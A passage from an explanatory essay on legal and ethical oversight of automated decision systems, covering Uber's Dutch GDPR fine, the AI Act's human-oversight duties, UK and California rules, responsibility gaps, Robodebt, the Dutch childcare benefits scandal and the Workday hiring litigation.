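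The AP found that Uber's systems automatically deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. When the software flagged possible fraud, such as a long detour, it temporarily suspended the account. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. In each case the driver could no longer earn money through Uber. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the AP treated these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process.

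On 21 August 2026, the AP announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber. Only Meta has received a larger fine under the GDPR. The maximum is 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. PPC Land puts that maximum at about €1.78 billion for Uber, so the fine was a little under half of it.

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes some of the facts. According to Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human review and let drivers dispute a suspension. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations, and adds that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*, instead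 reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivates accounts permanently by software alone, which would leave open whether it did so before.

The figure of 126 gives Uber limited support because it covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes temporary suspensions. The company's records, which a court can examine, should show whether a person looked at the permanent deactivations first. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge, so the appeal is worth taking seriously.

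Even if the fine stands, it will not settle how thorough a review has to be, because the AP found no review at all. But it is relevant to when a review happens. A driver who can dispute a suspension has already lost income by the time anyone at Uber reads the complaint. In the benefits office, the caseworker opens each flagged file before the office refuses payment, so its refusals are unlike Uber's suspensions. A flag that held up someone's money for six weeks before the caseworker opened the file would be much more like a suspension.

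The rule may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. Under the proposal, a company could let software alone make a decision even where a person could have made it.

### What a caseworker has to check

The official guidance closest to the benefits office's situation is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024), written for the Dutch government. It is about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for a manual check.

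The AP treats the selection itself as a decision, because almost any choice a system makes that affects someone can be one. Whether Article 22 prohibits it depends on the consequences. Answering extra questions or waiting longer for a tax assessment does not normally affect a person significantly. An unannounced home visit triggered by the computer alone would. Passing the risk label to other agencies or selecting the same person every year could too.

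A reviewer therefore has to intervene before a selection has consequences. He must know how the selection rule works and how it influences the final decision, and check whether the assumption behind it is true of the person selected. In the AP's example, the software selects first-time home owners because they often make mistakes on their tax returns, and the official has to find out whether this particular home owner made one.

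This is a demanding standard for the benefits caseworker. If two changes of address added 20 points to a claimant's score, he would have to establish whether her moves had made the claim wrong, not just confirm that she had moved twice. A caseworker who confirms the flag in ten seconds cannot have done that, whatever his formal authority.

Delay is harder to classify. The AP considers a late tax assessment a minor matter, but someone waiting for money to pay the rent is worse off than someone waiting for a tax bill. If the office holds back a claimant's payment as soon as the model flags her, the delay is arguably a significant consequence that no human has approved. Paying claimants until a caseworker has read the file would remove the problem.

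The office also pays 8,560 unflagged claims without review. The AP considered a similar group, taxpayers who receive an automatic assessment because the software did not select their return. It concluded that the assessment is an automated decision, but one based on the figures the taxpayer supplied rather than on a prediction about her. Dutch law allows public bodies to automate such decisions, and general administrative law provides the safeguards. The argument works well for claimants who receive what they are entitled to. For those who claimed too little, the AP adds that a careful authority should also use its software to check for mistakes that harm the citizen.

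Public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law only if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated the risk of discrimination beforehand and dealt with it.
- They check periodically whether discrimination occurs all the same.
- The selection has no consequences for the person until after meaningful human review.
- It does not automatically have other significant effects, such as through stored or shared risk labels.
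- The person can find out about the selection.

According to a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, these conditions apply to cases outside Article 22's prohibition. The office would therefore still have to test its model for bias even if a caseworker genuinely reviewed the decisions.

In August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) requested a plan for meeting all of these conditions except the last. According to the response from the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human review did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet show that it did. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate its compliance, so an office that has no records of its caseworkers' careful reviews is in nearly as much trouble as one where the reviews are careless.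 Useful records would include which documents the caseworker opened, whom he phoned and why he confirmed the flag.

The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, had already published practical guidance for organisations in July 2025. *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) warns that human review must not be merely symbolic, and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the result. It includes questions and examples but does not specify how long a reviewer should spend on each file.

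### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what reviewers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

| Clause | What the reviewer must be able to do | What this could mean in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
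| 14(4)(a) | Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies | The caseworker knows that the model misses 40% of wrong claims, and reports a sudden jump in flags |
| 14(4)(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | He keeps in mind that half of all flags are mistaken |
| 14(4)(c) | Interpret the output correctly | He does not read a score of 74 as a 74% chance that the claim is wrong |
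| 14(4)(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | He can pay a flagged claim |
| 14(4)(e) | Intervene or stop the system safely | Staff can halt the flagging after a fault without halting payments |

Under Article 26(2), the deployer has its own duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The office would therefore break the rules if it gave the job to untrained temporary staff, even if the supplier had provided an excellent override button and clear instructions.

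The clause on automation bias is the weakest of the five. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also finds that a duty to raise awareness is hard to enforce. In the benefits office, the supplier could put a warning beside every score, but the managers decide how many files a caseworker must finish in a day. A warning did not make the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment less likely to follow the discriminatory AI.

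Article 14 also serves a different purpose from Article 22. It requires that a reviewer be able to override the system, while whether Article 22 applies depends on what people actually do. If caseworkers never used the override, the supplier might still comply with Article 14, but the office could be making automated decisions. The two articles overlap in practice, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) uses Article 14 to help interpret human involvement under the GDPR.

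These duties are not yet in force for systems like the one in the benefits office. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the delay was meant to allow technical standards and other support to be ready first. The standards could make the delay worthwhile if they specify how to test oversight, which the Act leaves open.

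Until then, the GDPR remains the main source of enforceable rules on human involvement in the EU. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, plans an action on recruitment in 2027. Regulators could use it to ask employers how often recruiters depart from a system's ranking and what they look at before doing so.

### The UK's safeguards and the duty to inquire

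The UK has replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Article 22B restricts automated decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin. Article 22C contains the safeguards for significant automated decisions, such as the right to obtain human intervention. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

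The EU prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applies, while the UK generally permits them if the organisation provides the safeguards in Article 22C. An office whose caseworkers confirm flags without reading the files would therefore breach the basic rule in the EU. In the UK, it would owe each claimant the Article 22C safeguards, but it would probably have failed to provide them if it had wrongly classed the decisions as human.

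A caseworker who studies the file for forty minutes should meet the ICO's standard for human involvement. The claimant then loses her rights under Article 22C, although she can still go to the tribunal. If nobody reviewed the claim, those rights still apply, so a claimant underpaid because of the software could ask for a person to look at her case. Few underpaid claimants will know they have a reason to ask.

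An older rule of English public law may protect people when decisions about them fall outside Article 22A. It comes from *Tameside*, a 1970s case about a minister who ordered a council to go ahead with comprehensive schools. The rule requires public decision-makers to ask themselves the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information they need to answer it. In *AI in local decision making*, the law firm Browne Jacobson applies this to software, saying that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where an important input came from, or how relevant or reliable it is.

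The duty of inquiry has the advantage of applying whether software decides or only advises. Suppose the caseworker relied heavily on a score of 74, and nobody at the office had asked whether the notes used to train the model were reliable. The claimant could argue that the office had not informed itself properly, even if the caseworker had read her whole file. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* examines whether the same duty can support challenges to public bodies that fail to collect information about how their systems work as a whole. If it can, a claimant might also object that the office had never compared its errors across groups.

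The argument is sound in principle, but courts generally intervene only if no reasonable authority could have considered its inquiries sufficient. An office that had commissioned one mediocre audit might still defeat a challenge. The duty also applies only to public bodies, not to private lenders or employers, and a claimant has to know that software was involved before she can complain about it.

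Courts have had few opportunities to settle the question. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to combat the code* (2025) notes that there have been very few legal challenges to automated decision-making in the UK in ten years, although government uses it widely. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considers judicial review poorly suited to such decisions. The Commission points out that public law developed to hold human officials to account, and plans to recommend a legal framework for automated decisions by the state.

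### California's duty to corroborate

California has set a more concrete test for workplaces in SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles (2026), in *No Robo Bosses Act*, explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as a manager's evaluation, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

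The law does not cover benefits, but a similar rule would change the caseworker's job. At present, he can confirm a flag if nothing in the file contradicts it. Under a duty to corroborate, he would need evidence that the claim was wrong, and the flag would lapse if he found none. The missing payslip should not count as corroboration, because the model has already used it to calculate the score. He would have to phone the employer, and if the employer confirmed the wage on the form, the office could not use the flag to refuse the claim.

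SB 947 is less strict than this if employers can corroborate a score with the records that produced it. SmarterArticles raises the concern that a reviewer may check the machine "using the machine's own numbers". In 2018, a lawyer for Amazon described a system that automatically generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity, though the company later said that supervisors could override it. A supervisor who checked the system's measure of idle time against the same scanner data would only have confirmed that the system had calculated it correctly.

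Enforcement could be another weakness. Employees receive a notice only after the employer has acted, and they cannot sue under the law. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. If they caught one violation in 50, the average penalty would be at most $10 per violation, less than the cost of a proper review. The main duty also depends on whether an employer relies "primarily" on the system, and New York's experience with Local Law 144 suggests that some employers will say they don't.

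### Should the law require proof that review works?

None of these laws requires an organisation to show that its reviewers improve decisions. The AI Act comes closest because it requires effective oversight, and oversight that catches no errors is hard to call effective. But Article 14 describes what reviewers should be able to do, not what they achieve. The Dutch regulator expects periodic checks for discrimination in the selection, and SB 947 requires evidence about each worker. The benefits office could satisfy comparable rules without discovering that its caseworkers release 50% of mistaken flags in group A and only 30% in group B.

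When reviewers' involvement counts as meaningful, Article 22's prohibition or the UK's safeguards no longer apply to the organisation. It seems fair to require proof in exchange that the reviewers protect claimants. Training and authority do not guarantee that protection, because a caseworker can have both and still confirm nearly every mistaken flag. Agencies could get this proof by running experiments before they adopt a system, as Green proposes, and an office already using one could plant test files among the real ones.

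Opponents can reply that "improvement" has no neutral definition. In the benefits office, review releases 312 correct claims but also 72 wrong ones. If the two kinds of error matter equally, review clearly helps. But if paying a wrong claim is more than about 4.3 times as bad as stopping a correct one, the 72 mistakes outweigh the 312 corrections, and the office would do better without its caseworkers' review. A legislature would have to choose the ratio or leave it to the office, which has a financial reason to set it high.

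Small organisations could not produce the evidence. If its reviewers' true success rate were 50%, an employer that dismisses 12 people a year on a system's advice could measure that rate only to within about 28 percentage points. A strict rule would push such employers towards giving up either the software or the reviewers. Giving up the software might be no great loss, but employees would be worse off without the reviewers.

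People also value human involvement for reasons that have little to do with error rates. A claimant may want to tell someone why she moved house twice, even if that person makes no fewer mistakes than the model. She would lose that chance if the office could withdraw its caseworkers whenever a test showed no benefit. This is a good reason to keep her right to human intervention regardless of test results, but a weaker reason to let the office call a decision human when the reviewer hardly affects it.

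The SCHUFA judgment already relies on a pattern across many decisions, because it mattered that banks refused low scorers in almost all cases. There is therefore precedent for using statistics about other people's decisions to determine the status of one person's, though a lawyer might object to this. It would be better to measure how often reviewers catch mistakes than how often they agree with the software.

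The law could therefore set a narrower test than proof of overall improvement. Large organisations that rely on human review to avoid the rules on automated decisions should have to plant wrongly flagged test files, measure how many their reviewers release in each group, and give the results to the regulator. Smaller organisations could record the independent evidence for each decision, along the lines of SB 947. If reviewers released too few of the planted files, the organisation's decisions would count as automated and all the related protections would apply. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, but a caseworker who released only two of 100 planted files would fall below any sensible one.

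## Who is responsible when a decision is wrong

Someone whose payment was wrongly stopped needs somebody to put it right, whether the decision counts in law as human or automated. In the benefits office, the director can blame the supplier, the supplier can blame the caseworker, and the caseworker can blame the score. Philosophers and social scientists disagree about why responsibility gets lost in this way, and about whether anyone was responsible to begin with.

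### Learning machines, many hands and crumple zones

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines leave nobody whom it would be fair to blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose to act differently. With an ordinary product, the instructions pass control from the maker to the user. If a user burns down their house while using a candle normally, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

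A machine that learns upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that adapts to how people move around the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias calls such cases the responsibility gap. He thinks society will have to live with it, since giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

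The argument works best for systems that keep learning while people use them. The benefits model stays the same until the supplier retrains it, so the office can test each version before using it. The managers cannot predict which claims the model will wrongly flag, but they don't need to. One good audit would show them that about half of its flags are mistaken, and after that they could hardly call a mistaken flag unforeseeable.

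Matthias considers a program that looks for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its programmer accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers, and Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame him for the false alarms if everyone knew the program's limits. That seems fair to the programmer, but whoever introduced the program can still be asked what they arranged for healthy patients who were told they had cancer.

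In the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in 1980, so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that no single contribution seems to deserve much blame. This can happen whether or not a system uses machine learning. Everyone who shaped the claimant's flag, from the supplier's engineers to the caseworker, might have done an acceptable job by their own department's standards.

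Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign only because outsiders cannot find out who did what, and good records would solve that. It is harder to assign when complete records show a series of small, defensible choices that together caused serious harm. The failure then is that nobody had the job of checking the combined result.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how the wrong person can also get the blame. She compares human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame.

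The caseworker is in a similar position if he has ten seconds for each file. His name is on the decision, although he chose neither the model nor his workload. But this idea can be used to excuse too much, because a caseworker with enough time can still make his own mistakes.

### Is there a gap, or has nobody been given the job?

Deborah Johnson, an applied ethicist, replied to Matthias in 2015 that a responsibility gap would result from human choices, not from technology alone. People decide whether to build and use machines they can't control, and they can decide in advance who will be responsible for them. The law already assigns responsibility this way in other areas. In many countries, a dog's owner must pay for a bite they had no reason to expect, because the duty comes with keeping a dog.

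Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in responsibility that people tend to treat as one. There may be no one who deserves blame for a harm. The people involved may be unable to explain their part in it to each other. Citizens may be unable to get an answer from the officials in charge. And the people who should prevent harm may not know that this is their duty, or may lack the means.

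A rule that the director must answer for the model would help with the third of these problems, but it wouldn't make her blameworthy for a fault that nobody could have found. A written duty to check every file wouldn't help a caseworker who doesn't have time to do it. The paper criticises both those who dismiss the gap and those who expect one new legal or technical tool to close it.

Meaningful human control first became prominent as an idea in debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for it. First, the system has to respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, such as whether a claimant is entitled to the money. Second, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. In an organisation,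 that understanding is of little use unless the same person can influence the system.

Two public failures make it possible to check these ideas against what officials knew and did.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The Australian Computer Society gives a higher figure of 526,000 people who received notices. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after a government department pursued them for debts.

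Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began, according to *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, an account of the Royal Commission's findings in the legal journal LSJ. In November 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that it passed this document on at the time to the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme. But in January and February 2015 it told Human Services that the law might have to change. A brief to the human services minister, Marise Payne, mentioned the same possibility. On 20 February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed a minute about the plan.

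By the time the proposal was ready for Cabinet, it no longer contained the warning. The Royal Commission's report, as quoted by North Coast Voices, called this "a complete reversal of the legal position". The Commission concluded that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the Department of Human Services, knew the proposal was misleading. According to InQld's *Gross betrayal, dishonesty and collusion* (2023), the Commission found that she kept silent because Morrison wanted the plan and the savings depended on averaging.

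The department had later chances to stop the scheme. In January 2017, Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in the department, wrote to Campbell about the errors she was seeing. In March 2017, the department's chief lawyer, Annette Musolino, learned of the 2014 advice from an email. Starting that month, a member of the appeals tribunal ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed to a higher and more public forum nor changed the scheme. The government kept raising debts on averaging alone until November 2019.

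The two official investigations disagree about Morrison. The Royal Commission rejected his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, and found that he knew new legislation might be necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission examined six people referred by the Royal Commission and, in March 2026, cleared four of them, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. According to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*, it found that he failed to see that the advice was misleading because of shortcomings in the departments. Morrison says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the report clears him of misleading Cabinet.

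The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found corrupt conduct by two officials. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services staff during work on the Cabinet proposal. It also found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had engaged in intentional deception. Neither will face trial, because too little of the evidence is admissible in a criminal court.

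| | What they knew | What they could stop | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Services officials | Averaging did not fit the law | The proposal, by insisting on their advice | A finding of corrupt conduct against Wilson, but no prosecution |
| Human Services leaders | Social Services thought the law had to change | The proposal, and later the scheme | A finding of corrupt conduct against Withnell, but no prosecution |
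| Morrison | Disputed between the two investigations | The proposal | Public criticism in 2023, cleared of corrupt conduct in 2026 |
| Compliance officers | Many debts were wrong | Individual errors at most | They had to keep working on the scheme |
| People with debts | Their own earnings | Only their own debt, by appealing | They repaid money they did not owe |

In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission also found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct, 97 times in all. It had no power to penalise those who had already left. The government refunded the money it had collected and paid A$112 million to settle a class action, about A$280 a person before legal costs. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

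Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise here, because no part of the scheme was a learning system. Many people had a hand in the proposal, but investigators with access to the emails could still work out who had written or suppressed what. Several senior people understood the problem and could have acted, so the scheme met the second condition of meaningful human control. It failed the first because it did not take account of what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

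If the anti-corruption commission is right about Morrison, the case also shows why one person needs both knowledge and power. The lawyers knew that averaging was unlawful but couldn't stop it, while the minister, who had the power to stop it, didn't understand the problem. Counting their knowledge and his authority together would make the scheme look better controlled than it was. I think the minister bears more responsibility than this account suggests, since an earlier brief had raised the legal question and he could have asked for the answer in writing.

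The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that when officials have taken legal advice on whether a budget proposal needs new legislation, the proposal should state whether the Australian Government Solicitor has reviewed the advice and agrees with it. A minister who signed such a proposal could not easily claim later that they had not been told this.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For more than a decade, it treated many families as fraudsters because of small mistakes. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her own share of the fees might have to repay the whole year's allowance, often tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs. By 2025, the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Statistics Netherlands counted over 1,600 children of affected parents who had gone into care,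 although its research did not establish that the scandal caused this.

Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that from 2013 the authority used a learning model to help choose the families. The model scored applications, with nationality among its inputs. Staff reviewed the highest-scoring applications but were not told why they had scored highly. They could check a parent's paperwork, and any small mistake they found would seem to confirm that the model had been right.

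The authority also received early warnings. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised its treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, one of its own lawyers, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. In 2024, she became the state secretary in charge of repairing the damage.

Responsibility was spread more widely in the Netherlands than in Australia. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax authority applied it harshly, and ministers wanted to look tough on fraud. Parents who went to court usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the demand for full repayment until October 2019. In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee criticised all these institutions, including parliament itself.

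The consequences fell mostly on institutions rather than individuals. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte was prime minister again after the next election. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the authority. The data protection regulator fined it €2.75 million for its use of nationality and €3.7 million over a secret blacklist, but this money went from one part of the state to another. Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, or €1.2 billion for 40,000 parents, so the fines were about half a percent of the minimum compensation.

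This case illustrates the problem of many hands better than Robodebt does, because removing any single institution's mistake might not have saved the families. It also fits Matthias's argument better, since the model learned and the reviewers could not see how it produced its results. Even so, people chose to give the model nationality as an input, and the rule that turned a missing receipt into a debt of €30,000 did not come from the model.

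Elish's account, as she states it, does not fit either scandal well. Front-line staff had little control in both, but the main burden fell on the parents and welfare recipients, who had to disprove an accusation with documents that were often years old. An organisation that asks only whether its operators are being blamed unfairly could overlook the people it accuses.

### Workday and the supplier's liability in the United States

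In both scandals, governments ran their own systems. When an employer rents software from a company that also supplies thousands of other employers, a rejected applicant has to decide whether to sue the employer, the software company or both.

Derek Mobley sued Workday, which supplies screening software to employers. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. Workday replied that US discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that it is only a software vendor.

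The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the case against Workday continue because the statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. A company can therefore be liable itself if employers delegate to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. Judge Rita Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find workers for employers.

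The judge tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. Suppose a vendor sells employers a tool that it knows will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers don't know this. The employers did not intend to discriminate, and on Workday's argument the law would not reach the vendor, so nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. The judge said agency liability is meant to address this gap. She also saw no reason to treat a function differently because software performs it.

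The order distinguishes software that recommends and rejects applicants from software that mechanically applies an employer's own criteria. Under this reasoning, a supplier whose model exercises more judgement is more likely to count as the employer's agent. This is almost the opposite of Matthias's view that a maker becomes less responsible as its machine works out more for itself. The order's reasoning seems right where the supplier chose the training data and is the only one able to examine the model.

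In that ruling, the court assumed that Mobley's allegations were true, and no court has yet decided whether Workday discriminated. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. In 2026, the court also rejected Workday's argument, described by HR Dive, that federal age law does not protect applicants against disparate impact. That June, it let most of the claims under California law proceed, including those of people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state, who say that Workday designed and ran the screening from California. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that the court again treated Workday as potentially liable for its own conduct, even where its customer would not be liable under California law.

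More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up that group and to reject the wider class action the plaintiffs want, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The hearing is on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins, most of these people would have to sue individually, which few could afford.

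Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored, ranked or screened most of the people who joined the lawsuit. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and each decides which features to switch on. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. Workday also says that applicants described the same results, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

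That last comparison is weak evidence for the company. People who join a lawsuit about rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever employer they applied to. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers. Workday's point about who was scored is much stronger, but it also shows the disadvantage applicants face, because only Workday and its customers could have recorded who was scored.

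*Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) proposes that a company's responsibility should grow with its control over a system's design and data, its ability to foresee harm, and its exclusive access to the evidence. A supplier of hiring software might then have to keep a list of the applicants its model scored and give it to the court. The proposal concerns respect for human rights and does not make companies legally liable for every harm, so legislators would have to write such a duty into law.

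Employers also remain exposed to legal claims. Rana describes the case of iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission claim that its software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The case involved more than 200 qualified applicants, so the settlement came to less than $1,825 for each. Connecticut has since barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*.

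Private lawsuits now matter more in the US because the federal government has given up part of its enforcement role. In April 2025, President Trump told the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

### What a claimant can recover in the EU

The AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers but, as Corrêa and colleagues point out, it does not directly regulate who must compensate a victim. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have allowed courts to order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. If a victim showed that the company had broken a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that this fault caused the system's output. The Commission announced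 in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and did so later that year.

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. Courts judging whether a product is defective have to consider its ability to keep learning. A court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if this is likely and the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove. The manufacturer then has to disprove it.

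Liability without fault avoids much of Matthias's problem because the victim doesn't have to show that an engineer could have predicted the machine's behaviour. The manufacturer is liable for putting the machine on the market.

The directive, however, would do little for most people who receive a wrong decision. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Its preamble says that purely financial loss and discrimination are not enough by themselves for a claim. A claimant who went six weeks without her benefit could claim against the supplier if the delay caused diagnosed depression, but not for the interest on her overdraft. If a model rejected an applicant because of her age, she would also have to rely on other law.

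The withdrawn proposal would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it would not have given either of them an automatic right to compensation. Claimants now depend on national law and the GDPR, which allows compensation for financial and other harm caused by a data protection breach. They can use these routes mainly against the benefits office, and they still have to find the breach.

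### Contracts that move the cost

The office can try to recover its costs from the supplier through their contract. Duane Morris advises employers to review several kinds of terms. In a warranty, the supplier promises something about the product, for instance that it has tested the model for bias. In an indemnity, one side agrees to cover certain losses the other suffers. Audit rights let the customer inspect the system or its records.

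Suppliers' contracts often limit how much the supplier will pay. In the benefits office, 408 correct claims remain stopped after the caseworkers' review. If each claimant were owed €1,000 in compensation, the total would be €408,000. With a limit of €150,000, perhaps one year's fee, the office would have to pay the other €258,000 even if the supplier had caused every error.

A supplier can reasonably object that an unlimited indemnity would make it pay for the office's choices. If the managers lower the threshold from 70 to 60 to save money, the office should pay for the extra mistakes. The contract could make the supplier responsible for losses caused by faults in the model, and the office responsible for losses caused by the threshold, the workload or any use the supplier had warned against.

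None of these terms binds the claimant, who never signed the contract. She can still appeal against the office's decision, and the new Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to exclude their liability to victims. For the office, audit rights are probably more useful than a generous indemnity, because an indemnity pays out after someone has proved a fault, and the office may never find one without access to the model.

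### Dividing the duties in the benefits office

The office can prevent most of these disputes by deciding beforehand who must do what. Each duty should go to someone with the power to perform it. In the table, the system owner is the manager in charge of the model's daily use.

| | Duty | Power this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Director | Establish that the use is lawful, approve or reject the model, and answer to the minister and the tribunal | To refuse or end the use of the model, hire staff and pay compensation |
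| System owner | Set the threshold, test errors by group, test the caseworkers' review, and act on the results | To change the threshold and suspend flagging without asking the supplier |
| Supplier | Test each version, disclose its known errors, and correct faults | Access to the code and training data, and to results from the office |
| Caseworker | Check whether each flagged claim is really wrong, and report repeated errors | Time, the original documents, and authority to pay the claim |

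A minister would take over the director's first duty if the scheme needed new legislation, because the director cannot change the law. The minister would also have to answer to parliament for the whole scheme. Robodebt suggests that the legal advice should reach the minister directly and in full, from someone whose budget does not depend on the scheme's savings.

Suppose a correct claim from group B is stopped because of a missing payslip. If the payslip was in the file and the caseworker had enough time to look, the caseworker is responsible for the mistake. If the supplier's software failed to read the document, the supplier must correct the fault, although the caseworker should have noticed it. If the payslip is missing because employers in group B often don't issue them, the system owner should have found the pattern in the tests by group.

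Responsibility also depends on workload. If the system owner allows caseworkers ten minutes for each flagged claim instead of forty, they can barely read the file and have no time to phone an employer. The owner is responsible for many of the mistakes that a phone call would have prevented. If she asked for more staff and the director refused, the director is responsible, and the owner should have the refusal in writing.

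One objection is that such a list encourages people to do only what it says. An engineer who notices a problem with the threshold might keep quiet because the office is responsible for thresholds. To discourage this, everyone could have a duty to report serious faults to the system owner, who would have to reply within a fixed time. Colleen Taylor reported what she saw at Robodebt, but nobody was obliged to act on it.

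The claimant should not have to work out who was at fault. The office made the decision in its own name, so it should restore her payment and compensate her before it settles with the supplier. It should do the same even if nobody could reasonably have prevented the error. The director may deserve no blame in that case, but she chose to use a model that would make some mistakes, so the office, rather than the claimant, should bear the resulting losses.

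## How an organisation keeps control of a decision system

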